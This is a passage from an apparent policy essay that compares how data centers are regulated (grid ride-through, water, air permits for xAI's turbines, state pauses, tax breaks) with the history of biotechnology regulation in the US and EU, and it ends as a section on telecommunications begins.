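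Wind and solar plants are an even closer comparison, because they feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose settings largely determine how they respond to a dip. In August 2016, a California wildfire caused faults on several transmission lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar power cut out. NERC spent years issuing alerts and voluntary guidelines. FERC ordered binding standards in 2023 and approved the ride-through standard for inverter-based plants in July 2025, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

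By this comparison, data centers have had an exemption. NERC's rules cover inverter-based plants starting at about 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, as the title of Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs* suggests. NERC's first draft for computing used the same thresholds, but the version that went to ballot is looser and postpones the most important duty. A solar developer could reasonably argue that data centers should face the same rules.

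One objection to applying power plant rules to data centers is that a power plant sells a service to the grid while a data center buys one, and customers can normally switch off whenever they like. But the grid easily absorbs households switching off because their decisions are small and mostly independent. Thousands of nearly identical power supplies in data centers respond to the same voltage dip together, so their combined effect is large.

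Data centers also have much less reason than factories to fix the problem themselves, which is relevant to a ride-through rule. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to batteries costs a data center nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power is expensive, so designers set the equipment to switch at the slightest disturbance. A steel mill that trips may lose hours of production, so its owner already wants to stay connected.

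Savalia accepts that such rules are coming and wants data centers to help write them, but he says that some sites cannot ride through disturbances and would need design changes that take years. PJM's one-year deadline could be too short for those sites. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reports similar complaints from the industry, along with cost estimates in the billions of dollars. Savalia also asks utilities to publish how their breakers retry a line. That request is fair, because the 2024 loss came from two uncoordinated systems and a duty on data centers alone would address only one of them.

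### Would a neutral rule do as well?

Regulators considered broader categories than computational loads. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether large loads should have to register, and at the start of 2026 Texas officials were still discussing their rule in terms of "large electronic loads." By that summer, both were writing rules for computational loads.

The evidence for the narrower category is strong but incomplete. Data centers accounted for all of the demand that dropped off in Virginia in 2024. In Texas, all 24 events that ERCOT (2025) listed from late 2023 onward involved cryptocurrency mines. However, ERCOT searched its records of newly connected large customers, and most of that capacity consists of mines and data centers, according to ERCOT's Patrick Gravois, so the search could not show much about older factories.

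NERC also mentions similar incidents with oil and gas customers. ERCOT's data include an event in Far West Texas, the center of the state's oil industry, in which more than 370 customers together dropped over 1,500 MW. Only 41 of them dropped more than 10 MW each. Other kinds of demand besides computing can therefore drop suddenly after a fault, but an industry-neutral rule with a 50 MW threshold would probably have missed most of those customers too.

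A neutral rule could cover any customer above 50 MW whose demand would drop sharply after a routine fault. Unlike a rule limited to "computational" loads, it would include, for example, a hydrogen plant or battery factory whose electronics disconnected in the same way. But it would be harder to apply, because data centers are easy to identify, while a regulator using the neutral rule would have to know how a site will respond to a fault before deciding whether the rule applies. Sites outside the rule have no duty to provide that information.

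Texas planners already deal with this problem. When they don't know a large customer's settings, Savalia reports, they assume that it will disconnect whenever voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect. A customer that documents better performance gets credit for it. Regulators could apply the same assumption to every customer above the threshold and require ride-through only from those that fail to disprove it. A steel mill would have to bear the cost of filing a technical model, but it would not have to rebuild anything unless its own equipment posed the danger.

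NERC's category is a reasonable place to start because it is based on how equipment affects the grid. Whether the rule applies does not depend on who owns the servers or what they compute. For example, it covers a cryptocurrency mine that has never run an AI model, but not a 30 MW data center that runs only AI models.

AI matters more for another problem NERC has raised, which is rapid swings in power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging data, so the site's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds. PJM plans to develop limits on how quickly computational loads may change their demand. Steel mills are a good comparison because their electric arc furnaces also draw power in sudden bursts, and utilities have long limited the flicker that furnaces may cause for other customers.

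## Water, air, land and tax rules for data centers

Defenders of data centers often point out that golf courses and farms use far more water, and conclude that data centers need no special water rule. They are right about the totals. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023. Golf courses used roughly 550 billion gallons for irrigation in 2020. Farms drew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, so data centers consumed about as much water in a year as farms drew in three and a half hours.

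The on-site figure leaves out the water that evaporates at the power plants supplying data centers. The laboratory estimated this at about 211 billion gallons in 2023, twelve times the on-site amount but less than half of golf's water use. Such estimates depend heavily on whether they count evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, much of which would happen anyway. The power plant may also draw on a different river from the data center, so the sum of the two figures is little help in judging the effect on either river.

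On-site water use is growing quickly. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) projects that data centers could withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, about 1% of what American public water systems withdraw. Their share of the water that those systems never get back would be higher, at 4% to 7%, because data centers evaporate most of their water while households return most of theirs through the sewer.

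### The hottest day of the year

A water system has to be big enough for its busiest day, and data centers use unusually large amounts of water on their busiest days relative to their average. Many cool their servers with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with a requested maximum of 700,000 gallons a day and an average need of only 23,000. The maximum is about 30 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for typical customers.

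The Wisconsin site would use about 8 million gallons of water a year, less than a quarter of what an average American golf course uses. But that comparison leaves out the strain on the local utility, which needs enough pumps, pipes and treatment capacity to deliver 700,000 gallons on a hot day, when everyone else is probably using more water too. Most golf courses put little strain on the drinking water plant because they draw on their own wells and ponds or on recycled water.

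A county also can't learn from a national total whether its own creek has water to spare. Suppose a creek carries 10 million gallons a day in a dry August and its fish need 8 million. That leaves 2 million gallons a day for all users. A data center that takes half of that is a serious problem, even if data centers nationally use almost no water, and a golf course that takes the same amount is an equally serious one.

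Michigan requires anyone who wants to install pumps that can draw more than 100,000 gallons a day to first use a state tool that estimates how much the pumping would reduce nearby streams and harm their fish. The process is the same for a farmer, a golf club and a data center, and the state can refuse a withdrawal that would do too much damage.

A withdrawal permit does not cover a data center that buys its water from a city. The city holds the permit and has to pay for larger pipes. It can recover that cost by charging any large customer for the peak capacity the customer reserves, much as a minimum bill does for electricity.

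Both rules require someone to know how much water each customer uses, and nobody in Texas does. Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development* reports that only 28 of 377 companies answered a voluntary state survey on data centers' water use. Ignoring a separate, compulsory survey is a misdemeanor, yet only 17% of the data centers surveyed responded in 2025. Texas could learn a lot about their water use by enforcing the compulsory survey.

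Governor Greg Abbott has proposed requiring new data centers to use closed-loop or other water-efficient cooling. That would help in a dry county, but some of these systems use more electricity in hot weather, when the Texas grid is under the most strain. A permit or a peak charge would instead let operators choose evaporative cooling where water is plentiful and power is short. New York has so far taken a broader approach, requiring its environmental department to assess whether the state needs new rules for all large water users, including data centers, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

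### A power plant on trailers

In the dispute over xAI's gas turbines, the critics want equal treatment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, before the grid could fully supply it, and used gas turbines on trailers to provide the rest of the power. It had no air permit for them. The county health department said portable turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than 364 days. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines at the site and argued that anyone else would need a permit to run a power plant that big. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

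The turbines at that site were a type that utilities normally run for short periods of high demand. Running them around the clock causes more pollution, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), and the pollution in Memphis fell hardest on mostly Black neighborhoods.

xAI then did much the same thing across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permit. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. It says that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, about as much as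 a medium-sized power station.

Jones's *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the turbines stand about half a mile from homes and could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. A plant's potential emissions usually determine whether it needs a permit. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), from Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, put the nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons by October. The increase presumably reflects a larger plant.

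Exempting mobile engines from permits makes sense because the federal government sets emissions standards for engines in trucks and bulldozers when they are made, and an engine that moves around doesn't pollute any one neighborhood for long. That reasoning applies to a generator that a builder tows from job to job, but not to a row of turbines that powers one data center for months, even if the turbines are on wheels. The Environmental Protection Agency weakened xAI's position in January 2026 by treating portable and temporary turbines as stationary sources in its new emissions rule for turbines.

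The Justice Department nevertheless tried to stop the suit, arguing in June 2026 that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce the Clean Air Act, although the act lets private citizens sue polluters. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the department could join the case but could not end it on its own. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it could end the suit on its own.

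On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP's request to shut the turbines down during the case was still pending on October 20.

xAI's best argument is that it relied on what the regulator told it. Brown agreed that Mississippi had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. Reliance is a good reason to go easy on past penalties, which could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. It doesn't give the company a right to keep running without a permit, since the neighbors breathe the same air whatever the regulator wrote.

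Requiring a permit does not guarantee much protection, though. The Texas Tribune reports that one company applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, with a total capacity of 519 MW, at a data center near San Antonio. Texas approved them on January 14. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), dozens of emergency diesel engines at a single Texas data center could qualify for a general permit with no public notice or hearing. That permit is open to any industry and makes sense for a hospital with two backup engines, but it allows far more pollution at a site with more than 150 MW of them. Texas could fix this by capping each site's total capacity under the general permit.

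### Pauses in New York and Texas

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the environmental department to stop processing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until the state finishes studying their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects that need only local permits can go ahead.

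New York already reviews large projects in any industry for their environmental effects, so a pause on data centers needs a further justification. The best justification is that a review of one project can miss the combined effect of many. By May 2026, data centers had asked for nearly 12,000 MW of power, about a third of the state's record peak demand. New York has also paused another industry during a study. In 2008 it began a statewide study of high-volume fracking for natural gas and withheld permits while the study went on. That study lasted more than six years and ended in a ban, so developers have some reason to doubt that the data center study will take only one year.

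The exemptions are harder to defend. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium. A 60 MW research computer needs as much power and cooling as a 60 MW commercial one. New York may have good reasons to favor research, but those reasons have nothing to do with the grid or the water supply.

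The legislature had already passed a stricter bill with lower size thresholds. Its supporters were still pressing Hochul to sign it on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Opponents of such pauses say they cost jobs and help China in the AI race. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium over jobs, because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

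Texas followed on August 3, when Abbott told regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any more could move forward. The queue held more than 1,800 projects of all kinds, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). They had asked for about 474,000 MW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of the requested power. In his letter ordering the audit, Abbott (2026) said it was necessary because some data centers had not answered the state's survey on water and power.

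That reason supports delaying the companies that did not answer, but the audit also delays those that did. It also asks about noise, traffic and tax breaks, which have little to do with whether the grid can carry a project. State regulators conceded they have no explicit authority over these community effects and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes*. The grid operator planned to finish the audit by December 10. State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18, according to Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

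The Texas pause applies to grid connections, so it doesn't stop a data center that generates all its own power. Pomerantz cites a report that Amazon is developing such a site in West Texas, powered by 7,600 MW of gas. A long pause could therefore push developers toward generating their own power, the arrangement that causes the most air pollution.

### The tax break and the fast lane

While Texas was holding back data centers, it was also offering a tax break to attract them. Large data centers pay no state sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or electricity. The tax is 6.25%, so the exemption saves $62.5 million on every $1 billion of servers. Data Center Frontier reports that the exemption's cost to the state has grown from $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget to a projected $3.3 billion in 2028–29. The state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified, and found six of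 them out of compliance.

More than thirty states have similar exemptions. At the federal level, a July 2025 executive order by President Trump directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews for AI data centers that need more than 100 MW and to make federal land available for them.

The industry can reply that manufacturers get the same treatment. Texas does not charge sales tax on most factory machinery or on the electricity that runs it, and Congress exempted some subsidized chip factories from federal environmental review in 2024. The tax comparison rests on the sound principle that a sales tax is supposed to fall on the final buyer. If a state taxes a steel press and then the car made with it, it taxes part of the car twice.

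This reply works only if the state taxes what the data center sells. Texas taxes most of the price of data processing, so the comparison with a car factory holds up fairly well there. Many other states do not tax cloud services at all, so exempting the servers there means nobody pays sales tax at either stage. The Texas exemption also goes only to projects with at least $200 million of investment and 20 jobs. An accounting firm that buys its own servers pays the full 6.25%, although a principle against taxing servers would apply to it too.

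An industry can consistently ask for the same burdens as other industries and keep a special benefit if the benefit has its own justification. The AI race with China might be a reason to review a data center's permits first, but it doesn't affect who should pay for the power line or whether turbines need pollution controls. Some supporters of data centers want them billed like ordinary customers but treated as a national priority for permits. Each request needs its own evidence, and the second can't rest on the principle of equal treatment because it asks for special treatment.

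States can also attach special conditions to benefits, because a company that dislikes the conditions can turn down the benefit. Pennsylvania did this in August 2026. Utility Dive (2026) reports that developers of data centers above 25 MW get a faster state review if they agree to pay all the costs they cause and bring new power supplies. Those that refuse must get their local permits and any water authorizations first. The Data Center Coalition warned against changing the rules midway through a project, and that complaint is fair for companies that had already invested under the old terms.

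## Biotechnology: judging the product and ignoring the method

Biologists learned in the 1970s how to move a gene from one species into another, and by 1984 companies were preparing to sell the resulting products. The White House asked a working group whether genetic engineering needed its own laws or whether the laws for ordinary crops, drugs and pesticides would be enough. The group concluded that the existing laws were mostly sufficient, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) made that conclusion federal policy.

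The Framework divided engineered products among three existing agencies, mainly by use, and added no new statute or agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and most industrial microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took crops and other organisms that might damage plants. Officials said that existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and that a single biotechnology law would have had to cover products as different as vaccines and bacteria that treat sewage.

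The policy also assumed that the process of genetic engineering posed no special risks, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*. On this view, regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and ignore how it was made. This approach, called product-based regulation, is the parity argument in a pure form, since an engineered tomato faces the same rules as any other tomato. Process-based regulation applies special rules to products made with genetic engineering, whatever their characteristics.

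The Lenape potato gave good reason to doubt that the method was the danger. American breeders produced it by ordinary crossing and released it in the late 1960s, but they had to withdraw it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural poison.

American practice never quite matched the principle, though. USDA's 1987 rules applied only to genetically engineered organisms. A breeder who produced a similar plant by crossing did not need USDA's permission.

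### Where the old laws worked

The pesticide law fitted engineered crops well. In the mid-1990s, seed companies began selling corn and cotton with a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium that makes proteins toxic to certain caterpillars. Farmers had sprayed the bacterium on crops for decades. American law treats a substance intended to kill pests as a pesticide, so EPA could review the protein in the plant much as it reviewed the spray. Resistance was a bigger problem with the plants than with the spray, because insects fed on whole fields of toxic corn all season. EPA required farmers to plant some ordinary corn nearby, where susceptible insects could survive and breed with any resistant ones.

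The law also gave EPA limits to enforce when a product ended up where it wasn't allowed. The agency had approved StarLink, an insect-killing corn, only for animal feed because its protein might cause allergies in people. In 2000 a coalition of advocacy groups found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists later tested people who thought the corn had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein.

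FDA announced in 1992 that it would judge food from engineered plants by its composition, like any other food. Companies usually consult the agency before selling a new variety, but they don't have to. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) notes that FDA reaffirmed this voluntary process in 2024. Critics want consultation to be compulsory, and they have a point, since FDA depends on companies to come to it. The record on food safety has nevertheless been good. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed more than 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier to eat than foods from conventional ones.

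Crops with risks similar to those of conventional crops therefore reached farmers fairly quickly. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans went on sale in 1996, nine years after USDA's first rules, and more than 90% of American soybeans now have that trait.

### A grass made without a plant pest

USDA's authority came from laws against plant pests, which are organisms such as insects, fungi and viruses that injure plants. Its 1987 rules covered an engineered plant if the developer had used a plant pest to make it, as was the case for almost all engineered crops at the time. The standard method used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumors in plants by inserting its own DNA into them. Scientists replaced the tumor genes with the ones they wanted and often added a DNA switch from a virus that infects cauliflower. The finished crops were very unlikely to give other plants a disease, but the leftover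 pest DNA gave USDA a legal reason to review them.

In September 2010 the lawn company Scotts Miracle-Gro asked USDA to confirm that its new Kentucky bluegrass fell outside the department's biotechnology rules. The grass tolerated glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The gene for this tolerance came from thale cress, and the rest of the added DNA came from rice and corn. USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) agreed in July 2011. *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011) explains that the grass was not a plant pest, its new DNA did not come from one, and the method used to add that DNA did not involve one.

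Scotts had also developed a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass, a grass used on golf courses, with Monsanto. Its tolerance gene came from a strain of *Agrobacterium*, so it needed approval, and APHIS issued its *Record of Decision* after a petition and a full environmental impact statement. The risk of spread was real. Pollen from Oregon test fields had traveled as far as 21 kilometers, and the grass later established itself in the wild. USDA reviewed the bentgrass in depth and excused the other grass because of where the DNA came from, although both are wind-pollinated perennials and the source of a tolerance gene doesn't affect how far pollen travels.

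Two advocacy groups had asked USDA to use its separate power over noxious weeds on the bluegrass, and APHIS's *Noxious Weeds Program Proposed Rules* records that the agency assessed the weed risk and found too little harm to justify a listing. But new engineered plants did not routinely get this assessment. The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass* quotes Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that a plant without plant-pest potential "can escape regulation entirely."

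The same trigger also catches plants that pose little danger. ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Genetically Engineered Marigold With Red Flowers* (2026) reports that USDA cleared an engineered marigold with red petals in October 2026. The developer presumably used plant-pest material in making it. USDA's trigger has led to both of the errors that Roger Beachy, a plant biologist and former USDA official, warned about in Scientific American's *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* (2011), where he said that regulators who fail to adapt to new techniques risk regulating too much or too little.

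Even when a crop was inside the rules, USDA could consider only whether it was a plant pest. If the agency finds that a plant is not a pest, it must release the plant and loses its authority over it. The worst environmental problem with glyphosate-tolerant crops has been the spread of weeds that glyphosate no longer kills, because farmers sprayed so much of it. Those weeds make farming more expensive, but they don't make the crop itself a plant pest. In 2013 a federal appeals court confirmed that USDA could not keep regulating glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa on such grounds.

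### A salmon reviewed as a drug

The old statutes fit engineered animals even less well. The Framework's chart listed APHIS as the lead agency for plants and animals, and gave FDA a role when an animal would become food. Neither agency had a law for approving a new kind of farm animal. FDA eventually relied on its power over animal drugs and explained why in 2009 guidance. The legal definition of a drug includes articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and FDA reasoned that inserted DNA does that.

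The AquAdvantage salmon was the first food animal to go through this process. It is an Atlantic salmon with a growth hormone gene from a Chinook salmon and a DNA switch from an eel-like fish called the ocean pout, and it reaches market size in about half the usual time. Its developer, AquaBounty, opened a file with FDA in 1995, and FDA approved the fish in November 2015.

In a drug review, FDA checks whether the product is safe for the animal, does what the maker claims and leaves the food safe to eat. Most of the public argument was over whether the fish might escape and harm wild salmon. FDA could consider this mainly through a general environmental law that requires agencies to study the effects of their decisions. AquaBounty raised sterile females in tanks on land, which made harm unlikely. But in 2020 a federal judge ruled that FDA had not properly analyzed what would happen if the fish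 escaped and survived. He left the approval in place and ordered more analysis. Drug applications are also normally confidential, so for years the public could see little of the evidence.

The drug law explains only part of the 20 years. AquaBounty was a small company that took years to assemble its data, and FDA staff judged the fish safe to eat in 2010, five years before the approval. Senators from Alaska, where wild salmon is a major industry, fought the fish throughout. After the approval, Congress blocked its sale until FDA settled how to label it, and Americans could not buy it until 2021. AquaBounty stopped farming fish at the end of 2024 because it was short of money.

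FDA had wide discretion over which animals to review. In 2003 it declined to regulate the GloFish, an aquarium zebrafish that glows because of an added gene, although that gene also affects the animal's body. FDA noted that people don't eat GloFish and found no sign that they threatened the environment more than ordinary zebrafish. That was a sensible judgment about risk, but it was not based on the definition of a drug. In 2025 FDA approved a pig whose developers had deleted part of a gene to make it resist a costly virus, and it treated the deletion as the drug.

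### USDA tries to change the trigger

In May 2020, USDA replaced its 1987 approach with the SECURE rule. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations* describes the aim as judging a plant by its properties instead of the method used to produce it. The rule exempted certain plants that breeders could have produced conventionally, such as those with a single small change to their own DNA. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt and could ask APHIS to confirm this. Other plants went through an initial review of whether they could plausibly pose a plant-pest risk.

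The Congressional Research Service reports that certain reviews under the new rule took about 41 days on average, by USDA's count, and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would now escape oversight. The National Grain and Feed Association feared that the exemptions could disrupt trade, since foreign buyers might want to know about plants that nobody had to report.

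Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 Judge James Donato of the federal court in Northern California struck the rule down. Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reports that he found USDA had acted arbitrarily and capriciously, meaning without adequate reasons. But he rejected the argument that USDA had to use its power over noxious weeds, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal District Judge Vacates Key Provisions of US Department of Agriculture*. The ruling was therefore about how USDA justified the rule and left room for a better-explained version.

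The decision brought back the rules from before 2020, including the plant-pest trigger. The groups had sued to get more oversight, but a developer today can avoid that trigger as Scotts did in 2010, by using a gene from another plant. APHIS did not resume its petition process until March 3, 2025, three months after the ruling, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

USDA has been preparing a replacement and sent an interim rule to the White House for review in June 2026. An earlier official summary lists exemptions for plants that EPA already regulates and for products that USDA has already cleared (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*). Meanwhile, developers have kept using the old route. USDA cleared an American chestnut in August (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for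 Enhanced Blight Tolerance*), more than six years after its developers applied. Part of that delay came from the scientists' late discovery that they had been testing a different line of trees from the one they had described. In November the agency was inviting comments on a petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

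### Europe regulates the method

The European Union chose to regulate by method. Directive 2001/18 covers organisms with genes altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Each one needs a risk assessment and an authorization before release or sale. The directive exempts older methods of causing mutations with radiation or chemicals, which breeders have used since the first half of the 20th century to create thousands of varieties.

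Gene editing made that exemption look odd. Tools such as CRISPR, which scientists developed into an editing method in 2012, let a breeder change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place, while radiation scatters changes at random. In July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not extend to new mutation methods developed mostly since 2001. A plant with one deliberate change would therefore need the full authorization that a plant with hundreds of accidental changes could skip.

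The court's reason was defensible, since the older methods had a long safety record and the new ones didn't. But the ruling was hard to enforce. European laboratories advised that they could not tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. An importer could therefore break the law without grain tests detecting it, while a European breeder who followed the law had to pay for a full assessment.

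On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It came into force on July 16, but the European Commission says it will apply only from July 17, 2028, and that the old rules cover edited plants until then.

The regulation creates a Category 1 for edited plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edit may insert or replace at most 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. A plant may have at most three such edits in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and at most 20 for each copy of its genome, so barley, with two copies, may have up to 40 edits and bread wheat, with six, up to 120. A breeder can also insert longer sequences from plants that could be crossed with the crop. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, the law treats it like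 a conventional plant, except that its seed must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Other edited plants fall into Category 2 and still need authorization.

These limits measure how closely a plant resembles a conventional one, which is only a rough guide to whether it is dangerous. A plant does not become hazardous just because a change reaches 21 letters, and changing a single letter can make a crop tolerate a weedkiller. Lawmakers addressed this problem by barring two traits from Category 1, herbicide tolerance and the production of a known insecticide.

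The regulation's preamble acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique." European farmers already grow sunflowers that tolerate certain herbicides, but these varieties need no GMO authorization because they came from older breeding methods. If resistant weeds are the concern, the rule should cover those sunflowers too.

The table shows which special rules for engineered plants apply to each of four examples. The American column covers USDA's rules and assumes the developer used no plant-pest material.

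| Plant | United States, December 2026 | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluegrass with a gene from thale cress | None | Full authorization | Full authorization |
| Wheat with one small edit for disease resistance | None | Full authorization | Treated as conventional after verification |
| Wheat with one small edit for herbicide tolerance | None | Full authorization | Category 2 authorization |
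| Sunflower with herbicide tolerance from chemical mutation | None | None | None |

The reform covers only plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list among its limitations that there is still no route for edited farm animals and microorganisms. According to the regulation's preamble, this is because scientists know less about those organisms. That is a reason to review them more carefully, but it does not show that the 2001 procedure is the right kind of review.

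### What the two systems produced

American regulators have cleared more than a hundred engineered plant varieties for cultivation. European farmers commercially grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The EU has approved imports much more readily, and its livestock eat large amounts of engineered soy from the Americas.

Approval times are less favorable to the United States than this suggests. The economists Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler compared the two systems in *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops* (2017). American approvals took 1,321 days on average from 1988 to 1997, and 2,467 days from 1998 to 2015. The European average from 1996 to 2015 was 1,763 days. But the American count starts with the first field trials, while the European count starts when a company applies for approval, often for a crop it has already tested elsewhere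 and wants only to export to Europe. The figures therefore can't show that Europe is faster, but they do show that product-based regulation did not keep American approvals quick.

In 2011, the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies for the industry group CropLife International. The firm found that bringing a new engineered trait to market cost about $136 million and took 13 years, with about $35 million going to regulatory testing and registration. Those costs cover approvals in several countries, because farmers who export grain need foreign buyers to accept it. An American company therefore pays for European rules too, and the survey data can't be used to separate the cost of the two systems.

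Europe's rules are also only part of the reason it grows so few engineered crops. Public trust in food regulators fell in the 1990s after mad cow disease, and supermarkets removed engineered ingredients from their own brands. National governments blocked new approvals from about 1998 to 2004, and since 2015 they have been able to ban the cultivation of crops the EU has authorized. A product-based law might have changed little if shoppers and ministers had been just as hostile. In the United States, Monsanto shelved a glyphosate-tolerant wheat in 2004, before USDA had ruled on it, largely because farmers feared losing export customers.

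### Sorting by novelty and hazard

The National Academies' 2016 report proposed judging products without relying on either the plant-pest trigger or the method. Regulators would ask how new a plant's characteristics are, whether they could be hazardous, and how much people or the environment would be exposed to them. Developers would compare the plant's chemistry and gene activity with the normal range in varieties already on the market. The plant would need further testing only if they found a difference that might cause harm or that nobody could interpret.

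The committee wanted this approach to apply to conventional breeding as well. Regulators would then have examined the herbicide tolerance of Scotts' bluegrass wherever the gene came from, and done the same for a sunflower made herbicide-tolerant by chemical mutation. They would probably have cleared a red marigold quickly.

Canada has worked roughly this way since the 1990s. It requires a safety assessment for plants with novel traits, including herbicide-tolerant crops bred without genetic engineering. Developers have complained that they can't easily tell in advance what counts as novel, the problem of legal certainty that Koops raised about neutral rules. A regulator can reduce that uncertainty by publishing guidance and answering questions early, but it cannot remove it. The wider scope also gives conventional breeders regulatory work that they don't have in the United States or Europe.

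The proposal does not settle who has the legal power to act. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) examined whether the products expected over the next five to ten years would all fall into categories the three agencies may regulate, and which agency, if any, would regulate the rest. An agency whose statute lets it consider only plant pests can do little with scientific advice about other hazards.

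USDA is now considering an even more neutral system. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA wrote that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microorganisms, and asked whether it should regulate them under the same general plant-pest rules as other organisms. That would remove a distinction based on 1980s laboratory methods, and plants like the marigold would no longer need a special petition. But the bluegrass would still be outside the rules, and USDA's reviews provide little evidence about resistant weeds or the spread of a tolerance gene because they focused on plant-pest risk.

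Biotechnology therefore supports only a narrow version of the parity argument. Existing law worked for insect-killing corn because the pesticide statute applied to what made the corn risky. It failed for the bluegrass because the plant-pest test depended on which tools scientists happened to use in 1987. A law that names the new technology can go out of date in the same way, and so could AI laws that apply above a set amount of training computation. Europe's 2001 directive named the technology, and the EU took eight years after the court's ruling to adopt a replacement.

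## Telecommunications: different rules for the same call

An internet call sounds much like a copper-wire call, but until 2005 American law required only the copper-wire service to connect callers to emergency operators. The law classified communications services by the technology that carried them, much as USDA's plant-pest trigger classified plants by the tools used to make them.

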